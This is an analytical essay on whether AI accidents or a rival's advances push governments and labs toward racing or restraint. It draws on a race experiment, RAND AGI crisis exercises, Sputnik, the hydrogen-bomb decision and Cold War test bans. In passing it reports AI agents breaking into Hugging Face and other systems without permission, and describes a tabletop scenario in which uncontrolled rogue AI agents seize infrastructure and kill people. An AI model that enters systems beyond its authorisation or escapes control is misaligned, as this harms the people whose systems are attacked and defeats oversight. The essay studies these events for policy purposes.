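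The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time, which is weak evidence that risk matters at the low end. The researchers added this group only after seeing how the first players behaved. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis allows for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference in choices is no longer statistically significant.

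The payoffs help to explain why the higher maximum made so little difference. In a nine-round game against a rival who always plays Safe, a player can expect to earn the following number of tokens:

| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize, and even in the 90% group it adds only a 10% chance of a setback. The higher maximum mainly affects players who choose Unsafe throughout the game. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the players chose Unsafe more than once. Someone who won after choosing Unsafe 56% of the time had a 34% chance of losing everything in the 60% group and a 50% chance in the 90% group.

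### The rival's last move

Since the registered predictions had failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Because they chose what to test after seeing the data, these results are exploratory and need to be confirmed by a new experiment.

In their main analysis, the rival's previous move was the strongest predictor of a player's choice. A rival's Unsafe move roughly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next, which would raise an even chance to about 65% or 70%, depending on the version of the analysis. In the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, however, this effect narrowly missed statistical significance. The clearest predictor there was the player's own last move, and people who had just played Unsafe were less likely to do it again.

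The result behind the paper's title is less secure. Players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often, but the effect was significant in only one of the four regressions that included race position, and that estimate applies to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates point the other way, with those in the lead more likely to choose it again. The evidence that people copy a rival's unsafe choices is therefore stronger than the evidence that falling behind leads them to choose Unsafe. Even the copying is only an association, because each move depends on both players' earlier moves.

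Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players gradually adopt whichever strategy earns more. A maximum risk of 60% favours players who open with Unsafe and then copy their rival, while 90% favours those who open with Safe and then copy. So a greater danger could slow a race by changing the first move, which the other side then copies. But the volunteers behaved almost the same at 60% and 90%, and the model fitted them best when it included a lot of random behaviour.

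Suppose an accident convinces Halden and its main rival that reckless work is far more likely to ruin whoever wins, but leaves them level in the race. The experiment gives little reason to expect that this belief alone would make either company much more careful. They might respond more to each other's next moves. If Halden visibly delays its model and the rival follows, both could settle into caution, but one early release could end that caution. This is closer to the Chicago model, in which one firm's credible caution slows the others, than to Tan's, in which a player assumes that the rival will race anyway.

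The experiment can't show how people respond to a disaster, because setbacks came only after the final round. Each player learned the maximum risk at the start and never saw it rise, so the experiment compares people who faced different maximum risks throughout. One player's setback also did no harm to the other, and only a winner or a player who tied could suffer one. A player who was far behind could therefore choose Unsafe without danger unless they caught up, which may be one reason trailing players took more risks. If losses were shared, a company in last place would also suffer from a disaster it helped to cause.

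### An attack of unknown origin

RAND has put national security officials and analysts through simulated disasters of this larger kind. Rich Girven of RAND describes 52 runs of nine AGI crisis scenarios within about a year. In each two-hour session, a group plays the president's most senior security advisers, or another set of experts, and hears about a crisis that changes halfway through. Girven says the purpose is "not prediction but preparedness", so the published reports focus on what players wanted to know and to have ready. They don't give the number of players who favoured each option.

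In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the scenario closest to an AI accident. They ran it four times, starting in spring 2025, with a total of 50 participants. About a third were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it. A week later, the players learn that AI agents that no one controls carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's networks and seizing factories.

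The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very hard, since a government can't easily mobilise against a country while asking for its close cooperation. Players in every session also wanted the United States to set up a back channel with China on rogue AI before any such crisis.

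So the same deaths could lead to confrontation or cooperation, depending on what investigators concluded. The order in which the evidence arrives also matters, because players who feared further attacks leaned towards more aggressive measures, and a real government might take those measures during the week when China was still a suspect. Donald Hobson's scenario of a warhead whose origin stays unclear for a year would be worse in this respect, because governments would have much longer to act on their suspicions.

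Washington and Beijing could also cooperate against a rogue AI, for example by cleaning up infected networks together, and still compete to build the next model. Smith and colleagues list the plans that players thought the government should prepare. One is for keeping AI development going, and none is for halting or slowing it. In every session, at least some players argued that the country would need AI to defend against AI attacks, and wanted to be able to develop and deploy it quickly. The chief executive of Hugging Face drew the same conclusion from the breach of his company. But the players' task was to stop an attack in progress, and nobody played a developer who had to decide whether to release its next model.

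Other exercises in RAND's "Day After" format also produced demands for more capable governments. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions about a pandemic caused by a virus that someone designed with AI and accidentally released. The resulting proposals include closer monitoring of how dangerous AI spreads, better outbreak surveillance, and more intelligence and counterintelligence. Such measures could help a government notice the next accident without slowing any developer much.

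*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model, the fictional FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials found that they depended on whatever information the developer chose to share, and that negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis. Both problems bear on lc's prediction that an angry public would quickly get strict rules for the whole industry. A government that learns about an accident mainly from the company responsible is poorly placed to write rules for that company's competitors.

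### A rival with a crash programme

In another RAND scenario, the shock is a rival's progress and involves no deaths. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, summarise six sessions in which players first learn from American intelligence that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has already reached AGI and asks for direct government support.

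The players soon began discussing speed. They looked for what was holding American companies back, and often recommended more capital and looser energy regulation. They also considered giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

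The players disagreed about whether to race. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or obstructing China's. Others worried more about the safety risks and were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing. The split fits the RAND race model, in which mutual restraint can hold once the shared loss is large enough. The players had all heard the same briefing, so the news alone did not decide their advice. It also depended heavily on which danger they already took more seriously.

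Comparing the two scenarios gives only weak support for the idea that news of danger produces cooperation while news of a rival's lead produces a race. In Robot Insurgency, the threat is already loose and hostile to everyone, which gives China an obvious reason to help. In Two Moonshots, the danger is still hypothetical, and the American company is asking for help to go faster. The reports also describe different sets of sessions, and neither gives the counts needed to compare the players' choices.

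### What the designers build in

Some games require players to race. In Intelligence Rising, players run governments such as the United States and China, and developers such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. The game began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and became a more structured tabletop game in 2019. It is partly meant to make players more aware of the catastrophic risks. Players who race are partly doing what their roles require, so the game is better suited to exploring how a crisis might disrupt a race than to showing whether developers and governments would race at all.

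Designers also choose which other events accompany the accident. *Responding to the Unknown*, an exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, starts with a possible loss of control at a frontier developer, followed by signs of foreign interference and then the possible discovery of AGI. Because players face all three in one scenario, an observer can't tell which one influenced their decisions.

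The opponent's behavior may also be a product of the game's design. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise called *Red Kraken* in July 2026. Members of Congress played the American side and an AI agent played Beijing. Whether restraint helps the American side depends on how the agent responds, and the agent's choices are uncertain evidence of what Chinese leaders would do. CSIS's account of the exercise also treats the Hugging Face breach and a speech Xi Jinping gave a day after OpenAI's disclosure as signs of the same new age, which presents an accident at an American company as part of a contest with China.

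Even when the story and players are fixed, someone has to rule on whether each action succeeds. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) studies these rulings using a seven-role exercise about the Hugging Face breach, with rival labs as one of the roles. Each proposed action comes with a stated probability, arguments for and against it, and its effects if it worked. The exercise originally yielded four findings, each from a single event, such as the lab's decision to open part of its records to outside investigators. Each finding would have disappeared if the judge had ruled the other way on that event. The players in the study's own runs follow fixed scripts and don't react to rulings, so those runs can test the judging but not how a frightened competitor behaves.

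The Robot Insurgency sessions can't separate these influences, because every group suspected China first and learned about the rogue AI afterwards. Organisers could separate some of them by randomly giving half their groups an accident with a suspected Chinese connection and the other half the same accident without one. A survey experiment could make this comparison with thousands of respondents instead of a dozen. To measure competitive pressure, researchers would need to ask separately about support for slowing down together with China and for slowing down alone, since a frightening accident could easily make the first more popular and the second less so.

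## When the shock is a rival's advance: Sputnik and similar cases

The players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise reacted to an invented Chinese advance. American politicians faced a real advance by a rival on October 4, 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A "Sputnik moment" now means a rival's success that jolts a complacent country into action. Sputnik helped to start a race, but the president resisted it for months, much of the machinery for it already existed, and some of the scientists the shock brought into the White House argued for restraint.

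### What Washington already knew

Sputnik was an aluminium ball slightly larger than a basketball, and it did little more than send out a radio beep. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) shows that it surprised the American press and public but not the government. In December 1955, intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. In March 1957, they concluded that this could happen by the end of the year. The CIA says its scientific intelligence office reported in June that a launch was imminent.

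The United States might have launched a satellite before the Soviet Union. The Army had proposed one based on its existing Redstone rocket that could have been ready a full year before the Navy's Vanguard, but in 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower's administration chose Vanguard. Eisenhower wanted a satellite that looked scientific, revealed no missile secrets and diverted nothing from the missile programme, which he cared about more. He also hoped to send up spy satellites later, so he wanted other countries to get used to satellites passing overhead. One of his aides, Nelson Rockefeller, warned that the prestige at stake made this "a race that we cannot afford to lose", and CIA officials also warned him.

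For two years, US officials had good information about Soviet progress but did not hurry, because Eisenhower didn't think the country would lose much by coming second. In October 1957, voters, reporters and members of Congress all learned of Sputnik at once, and some of them thought the loss was enormous.

### How the satellite became a crisis

The uproar took several days to build, according to NASA's history of its own origins. On October 8, Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles told Eisenhower that the Soviets had unintentionally done the United States a favour. Their satellite had crossed many borders without protest, which helped establish the freedom of space that American spy satellites would need. The next day Eisenhower told reporters that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air" and that it posed no additional threat.

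Many people concluded that President Eisenhower was out of touch. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said the Soviets now undoubtedly had a missile that could carry hydrogen bombs across oceans. The editor of *Aviation Week* demanded to know how a much poorer country had caught up. On the night of the launch, Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, started planning an investigation. According to NASA's history, he saw both an important national issue and a chance to advance his career and his party.

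The minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for October 10 show officials trying to keep to their existing plan. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, was very worried that the country's scientists would be drawn into a race to do everything before the Russians. Eisenhower told everyone present to say that the government had a good plan and would stick to it. But Arthur Larson, one of his officials, wondered whether the plan was still adequate and suggested aiming to be first with a manned satellite or a trip to the moon.

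The same minutes record a Soviet offer to carry American instruments on a Soviet satellite. Quarles said the government was inclined to find a good reason to refuse, because American instruments were better and the United States would lose more than it gained. So even officials who denied being in a race judged cooperation by which side would gain more.

On November 3 the Soviets launched a second satellite, carrying half a tonne of payload and a dog named Laika. On December 6 the first complete Vanguard rocket rose about a yard from its launch pad, fell back and exploded. By NASA's account, this accident strengthened the push for a national space programme. The explosion threatened nobody far from the launch pad, so Americans could treat it as more proof that they were behind.

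### What changed, and what was already under way

Eisenhower yielded in stages. The day before his press conference, he had quietly asked for an Army rocket to be prepared, and it put the first American satellite, Explorer I, into orbit on January 31, 1958. A week later the Defense Department gained the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds long-range military research. Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA in July and the National Defense Education Act in September. The education act lent money to students and paid for teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages. Supporters of federal aid to education had been losing in Congress for years, and Sputnik let them present their bill as a defence measure.

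| | Before Sputnik | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Vanguard, due in 1958 | Vanguard plus an Army rocket |
| Civilian aerospace agency | National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, with 8,000 staff | NASA, with 8,240 staff and about $340 million |
| National Science Foundation | About $40 million (fiscal 1957) | About $134 million (fiscal 1959) |
| Federal education aid for defence | None on this scale | About $1 billion over four years |
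| All national defence spending | About $45 billion (fiscal 1957) | About $48 billion (fiscal 1960) |

Science and education gained a lot relative to what they had before. But NASA began with almost the same staff as the agency it replaced, and total defence spending grew by only about 6% in three years, before adjusting for inflation. When Republican leaders raised the idea of a moon rocket in February 1958, Eisenhower said he would rather have a good Redstone missile, since "we didn't have any enemies on the moon". The huge sums came after another shock, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth in April 1961. The following month the new president, John F. Kennedy, committed the country to a moon landing, and NASA's yearly budget rose from under $1 billion in fiscal 1961 to more than $5 billion in fiscal 1965.

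The Gaither report, a secret study of how the United States would survive a nuclear attack, was commissioned six months before Sputnik, though it is easy to mistake for a response to the launch. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on its origins, the National Security Council authorised the study in April 1957 as part of a review of fallout shelters. The report, the Security Resources Panel's *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), reached the council four days after the launch of Sputnik 2. Its proposals would have cost about $44 billion over five years, roughly half of it for shelters.

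Accounts differ on how much influence the panel had. Snead argues in *The Gaither Committee, Eisenhower, and the Cold War* that the panel's recommendations led to increases in defence spending and in the nuclear arsenal. *President Eisenhower talks about science and national security*, which reposts a History.com article, says that Eisenhower raised funding for missiles and civil defence but ignored most of the other recommendations. Both can be true, because spending rose, but by much less than the panel wanted. The council's formal response in January 1958 included ordering another series of reports.

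### A missile gap that did not exist

Sputnik's rocket could also serve as an intercontinental missile, so Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have a large missile force. In 1958 American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles by 1962 at the latest. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. After the first spy satellites sent back photographs, a National Intelligence Estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers, and later accounts suggest the true number was about four.

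Eisenhower had doubted the missile gap, partly because U-2 spy flights had not found the missiles, but he could not explain his doubts publicly without revealing the flights. Kennedy's government continued to build missiles after the gap had disappeared, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

In some race models, rivals compete less intensely when they learn that one is far ahead of the other. In this case the United States was far ahead, but the evidence was secret and the public believed it was behind. News of a rival's lead can therefore raise competitive pressure even if the lead isn't real. AI companies and governments might make the same mistake, because they can see a competitor's impressive demonstration but not its computing power or unreleased models.

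### The scientists in the White House

Sputnik also gave scientists better access to the president. On November 7, 1957, Eisenhower announced that James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would be his science adviser. A committee of scientists that had worked inside the defence bureaucracy moved to the White House and became the President's Science Advisory Committee. An early report by the committee, in March 1958, explained the importance of space but recommended a cautious pace, according to an introduction to the National Security Council's minutes for December 1957.

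The committee's members had more effect on nuclear weapons tests. Until then Eisenhower had heard about testing mainly from Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and from weapons physicists such as Edward Teller, who opposed a test ban. Within weeks of Sputnik, the physicist Isidor Rabi urged Eisenhower to stop the tests, arguing that the United States was ahead in warhead design and that a ban would preserve its lead. In spring 1958 the committee advised that a ban would be in the American interest, and its members later supported the talks that accompanied a pause in testing and eventually led to the 1963 treaty.

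Fear of radioactive fallout had been growing since 1954, so Sputnik did not cause the test ban, but it helped people who wanted limits get a hearing. Rabi's case shows that a competitive motive can support restraint. A country that thinks it is ahead in one technology has something to gain by freezing it, even while trying to catch up in another, though the side that is behind has less reason to agree.

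### The Soviet bomb of 1949

Washington had been through a similar shock eight years earlier. In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive air near the Soviet coast, and President Harry Truman announced that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. In 1945 most American atomic scientists had expected the Soviets to need four or five years. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and later a member of Eisenhower's science committee, writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that it took them four years and six weeks. Most officials and members of Congress were still greatly surprised.

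Teller, Strauss and several others wanted to answer with the "Super", a hydrogen bomb that would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission asked for an opinion from its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee met for two days in October 1949, and all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the Super (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

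Their report gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. But they warned that the bomb's power would have no upper limit and that its only use would be to destroy very large areas, so building it meant preparing to kill vast numbers of civilians. It might not destroy more per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional promise not to build it. They responded to the objection that the Soviets might go ahead anyway by arguing that an American programme would not deter them from trying, and that the United States could retaliate against any attack with its large stock of atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Rabi preferred to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

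None of the eight asked the country to stop competing. The same report recommended studying how to produce more material for atomic bombs and called for more work on battlefield weapons and on using small fusion reactions to make atomic bombs more efficient. The members wanted to forgo one weapon because they thought the United States would lose little without it.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called a world in which only the Soviets had the hydrogen bomb "intolerable" and said that American restraint would not prevent others from developing it. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, added that the Soviets might have started years earlier and would not believe an American promise to hold back. He also worried that if the United States made such a promise and later changed its mind, the reversal might look like preparation for war. A public promise of restraint can thus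 make it harder to resume work, which is one reason a cautious government may refuse to give one.

The debate included one argument that the bomb would harm its owner as well as its target. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949) raised the possibility that about ten such bombs could pollute the atmosphere to a dangerous extent. Two weeks later Strauss told Truman that, according to new studies, it would take many hundreds. That estimate removed the strongest reason to expect harm to the owner. The remaining objection was mainly a moral one about what the bomb would do to other people, and the Joint Chiefs said that military considerations decisively outweighed it.

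The five commissioners voted three to two against building the Super at that time. Even the two in favor, Strauss and Gordon Dean, suggested first approaching the Soviets in secret about controls on weapons of mass destruction. There was little time for that because Congress's atomic energy committee was preparing to act on the Super. The commissioners warned Truman that leaks and inflammatory speeches would dominate the debate if he did not speak first.

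Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* (2009) describes the meeting on January 31, 1950, at which Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb. He asked whether the Russians could do it, and everyone agreed they could. "We have no choice, we'll go ahead," he said. In asking what the Russians could do, Truman treated the Soviet programme as fixed, as players in Tan's race model treat their rival's. The advisory committee had asked instead how much worse off the United States would be if it held back and the Soviets did not. Truman could also decide without finding out whether Stalin would accept a joint pledge, and he went ahead without offering one.

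As after Sputnik, the shock changed particular programmes sooner than total spending. Truman's defence secretary went on trimming the budget after the Soviet test. In April 1950, NSC 68, a policy review that Truman had ordered along with the hydrogen bomb, called for a massive military build-up. He was still studying it when the Korean War began in June.

### What restraint might have cost

The United States exploded its first true hydrogen bomb, a 10-megaton device called Mike, in November 1952. The Soviets tested a much smaller bomb that used some fusion fuel in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. York used these dates to estimate what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice.

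In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets ignore American restraint and test their hydrogen bomb in November 1955. He assumed that their 1953 test would have alarmed Washington into a crash programme, helped by better computers and continuing work on smaller fusion reactions. The United States would then have tested its first hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. At worst, it would have been a few months behind the Soviets, which York thought mattered little because a country needs years to turn one successful test into an arsenal. Meanwhile, the United States would have had a large stock of atomic bombs, including some of a 500-kiloton design that it tested in 1952.

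York thought it more likely that, without Mike, the Soviet hydrogen bomb would have arrived some years later than it did, and after the first American one. Mike had shown the Soviets that a far more powerful design was possible, and its fallout may have given them clues about how the design worked. If York was right, the competitive pressure Truman felt was much greater than the actual risk of waiting.

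York's argument is persuasive about the military balance, but less so about the chances of avoiding the weapon. By his chronology, both countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time, so Stalin was not simply reacting to Truman. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. York himself thought restraint had much less than an even chance of leading to an agreement to stop the hydrogen bomb. He thought that chance worth taking because the downside was small, but he relied on a quarter of a century of later evidence to show how small it was, while Truman had only four months to decide.

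### "Sputnik moments" in AI

Commentators have applied the Sputnik comparison to AI at least twice, once to China and once to the United States. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China, and in May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, in *AI Superpowers* (2018), called these victories China's Sputnik moment. Two months after Ke Jie's defeat, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan.

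AI was already on Beijing's agenda before AlphaGo, though the timing is consistent with AlphaGo having influenced the 2017 plan. China's 2015 "Internet Plus" policy named AI as a priority, and that year the head of the search company Baidu called for a national AI project. AlphaGo probably made the government's plans more ambitious and more urgent, but it is hard to say by how much. The 1 trillion yuan figure is a target for the industry's size, not a measure of additional state spending. The 2017 plan also called for AI laws, ethical norms and safety standards. As with Eisenhower's science committee, a drive to catch up created some room for people who worried about the technology.

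The American case began on January 20, 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as the best comparable American model and reportedly cost much less to develop. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would bring some releases forward. His statement is direct evidence of competitive pressure, although OpenAI had already announced that its next model was about two weeks away.

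Most of the policy and spending that people associate with the DeepSeek shock came before it. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI safety order on the day of R1's release and ordered a new, less restrictive policy on January 23, four days before the stock market fell. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a data-centre project of up to $500 billion, on January 21, and Microsoft and Meta had also published large spending plans for the year. Supporters of these decisions gained a new argument from R1, and the administration's plan of July 2025 explicitly invoked the space race. The April 2025 restriction on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China is a clearer candidate for a change that followed the shock, but the administration reversed it within months.

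DeepSeek also differed from Sputnik in that it showed China was close behind, whereas Sputnik seemed to show that the Soviets were ahead. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) traces R1 to an American release four months earlier, OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and they redirected their efforts towards it. York's account of Mike describes the same effect, though the Soviets needed three years to catch up.

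If rivals can copy an advance within months, being first is worth less, which in Tan's model weakens the motive to rush. Investors sold Nvidia shares apparently for a related reason, since R1 suggested that good models might need fewer expensive chips. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the race has no finish line and that each country's spending creates the threat the other responds to. They acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, such as the one in advanced chip-making machines, and that self-improving AI might compound a lead, though they doubt it would. A government that takes the possibility of self-improving AI seriously could regard even a four-month lead as decisive, and R1 would then be a reason to hurry.

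### Which AI crises would resemble Sputnik

Sputnik harmed nobody and gave Americans no reason to think that rockets endangered the country that built them. The United States could respond by building more rockets without fearing that they might escape its control and attack it. The hydrogen bomb came closer to posing a danger to everyone, but officials went ahead once that danger seemed remote. These cases therefore suggest that if people interpret an AI crisis as news of a rival's lead, governments will probably add money to existing programmes, create some new institutions and find it hard to stay calm in public, even if their own experts are not surprised.

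The prediction doesn't extend to every alarming event. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company, so the breach did not show Americans that China was ahead. Suppose Halden were a Chinese company and the six banks were American. Members of Congress could describe the incident as an attack, an accident or proof that Chinese agents were better than American ones. Sputnik would be a good guide to their reaction if the last view prevailed. If they instead concluded that neither country could control such agents, the better comparison would be with dangers that frightened both Washington and Moscow.

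## When rival states are frightened by the same danger

Sputnik frightened only one side, but other Cold War events alarmed both Washington and Moscow. After two of them, the governments agreed on limits. They stopped nuclear testing for almost three years from 1958, and in 1963 they set up a direct line between their capitals and gave up testing above ground. Both kept adding to their arsenals throughout.

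A shared scare can lead to such limits because each government learns from it that the danger is greater than it thought and that its rival is afraid too. A government can infer this fear when the rival's leader backs down in public or makes a concession that his generals dislike. In RAND's race model, restraint lasts only if both sides expect a large shared loss, so a government that believes it is alone in its fear has little reason to hold back.

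A frightened rival may still sign an agreement and cheat. Governments therefore tend to start with small concessions that are easy to check, so that they would lose little if the other side cheated and would soon notice. Few such steps slow anyone down, because a measure that greatly slowed a rival's progress would give it a strong reason to evade the rules.

### Fallout and the pause in testing

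On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would add almost nothing to the yield. Wind carried the fallout over inhabited atolls, and the Americans evacuated more than 200 islanders. Fallout also landed on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, outside the zone the United States had declared dangerous. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September.

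A month after the test, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on nuclear testing. By August 1955 more than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs, and in January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations an appeal from more than 9,000 scientists. Fallout was a shared loss, since radioactive strontium turned up in milk in countries with and without the bomb.

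Bravo also showed how powerful the hydrogen bomb was. Strauss told reporters at the end of March that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city. In July, Winston Churchill's cabinet decided that Britain would build its own. The American, Soviet and British governments carried out 16 tests between them in 1954 and 116 in 1958, so testing grew alongside protest for more than four years.

The pause began in stages. The Soviet government had just finished a series of tests when it announced, on March 31, 1958, that it would stop if others did. The Americans and the British kept testing through the summer. Experts from both blocs met in Geneva that summer and concluded that about 180 monitoring stations on land and at sea could detect explosions down to roughly 5 kilotons. Eisenhower then offered to suspend testing for a year from October 31. After some last Soviet tests in early November, all three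 countries stopped testing without a treaty.

Eisenhower gave up little by stopping nuclear tests. American weapons scientists had carried out 77 tests in 1958, and Rabi had been telling him since Sputnik that a ban would preserve the American lead. The pause also did not affect warhead production. Between the end of 1958 and the end of 1961, the American stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads to about 22,200, and the Soviet stockpile grew, by outside estimates, from fewer than 1,000 to about 2,500.

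In August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began on September 1. It carried out 59 tests that year, including a 50-megaton bomb, still the largest in history. Such a series takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been getting ready while their diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The Americans resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962. Many Americans concluded that a country that stops testing should stay ready to start again.

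The Bravo test made fallout a political issue, and without the public fear that followed, Eisenhower would have had less reason to consider a pause. But the timing depended more on the fact that both sides had just completed large test series, American advisers thought their country was ahead, and the Geneva experts had agreed on a way to detect cheating.

### After the Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. The standoff that followed lasted 13 days. Kennedy later put the chance of escalation to war at between one in three and even. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025) uses his estimate to show how close an arms race brought the United States to destruction. American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long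 message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing terms. On October 27, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission.

Kennedy and Khrushchev both saw how easily a war could start against their wishes, and that the other wanted a way out. Khrushchev publicly withdrew his missiles, and Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, a concession that would have been hard to defend at home.

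Two agreements followed within a year. On June 20, 1963, the governments agreed to create the hotline, a teletype link between Washington and Moscow that opened on August 30. On August 5 they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground. The competition in weapons continued:

| | 1962 | 1970 |
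|---|---|---|
| Soviet intercontinental missiles | A few dozen | About 1,300 |
| American intercontinental missiles | 200 to 300 | 1,054 |
| Soviet warheads (estimate) | About 3,300 | About 11,600 |
| American warheads | About 25,500 | About 26,000 |
| American and Soviet nuclear tests | 175, most of them above ground | About 55, all underground |

Over the whole Cold War, each country carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric testing quickly, so the military's support for the limit depended on a commitment to keep competing within it. The treaty did end most of the shared loss, because American, Soviet and British tests no longer spread fallout around the world. It also reduced much of the protest movement's support, although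 the weapons remained.

The crisis was only one cause of the restraint. American negotiators had proposed a direct communications link in April 1962, six months before the crisis. Eisenhower had suggested a ban on atmospheric tests alone in 1959, and Kennedy and the British had offered one in August 1962, which the Soviets rejected. Drafts already existed, and after the crisis the leaders wanted to use them. They also had other reasons for restraint. Both countries had just finished the busiest year of testing in history, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, which was building its own bomb.

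The crisis also only partly explains the Soviet build-up. In April 1962, before the crisis, Moscow had approved the heavy missile that NATO called the SS-9. In March 1963 it approved the lighter SS-11, which made up most of the later force. Khrushchev had sent missiles to Cuba partly because he had so few at home that could reach the United States, and once that failed, the remaining way to close the gap was to build more long-range missiles. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told the American negotiator John McCloy that Americans would never be able to do this to his country again. Khrushchev's successors, who took over in 1964, were also more generous to the military. The crisis therefore probably strengthened a build-up that had already begun, in the same months that it made a test ban possible.

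### The September summit

Relations between the United States and China in 2026 follow a similar pattern so far, with talks about shared dangers alongside open rivalry. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) covers an understanding that the White House published in a written statement in November 2024. Little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing and, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*, agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months later, so the breach did not create the dialogue, though it and the incidents that followed may have made both sides take it more seriously.

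By the time Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, American developers had disclosed several more cases of agents entering systems without permission. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on an incident channel in the preparatory talks (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Some people compared the idea to the Cold War's red telephone.

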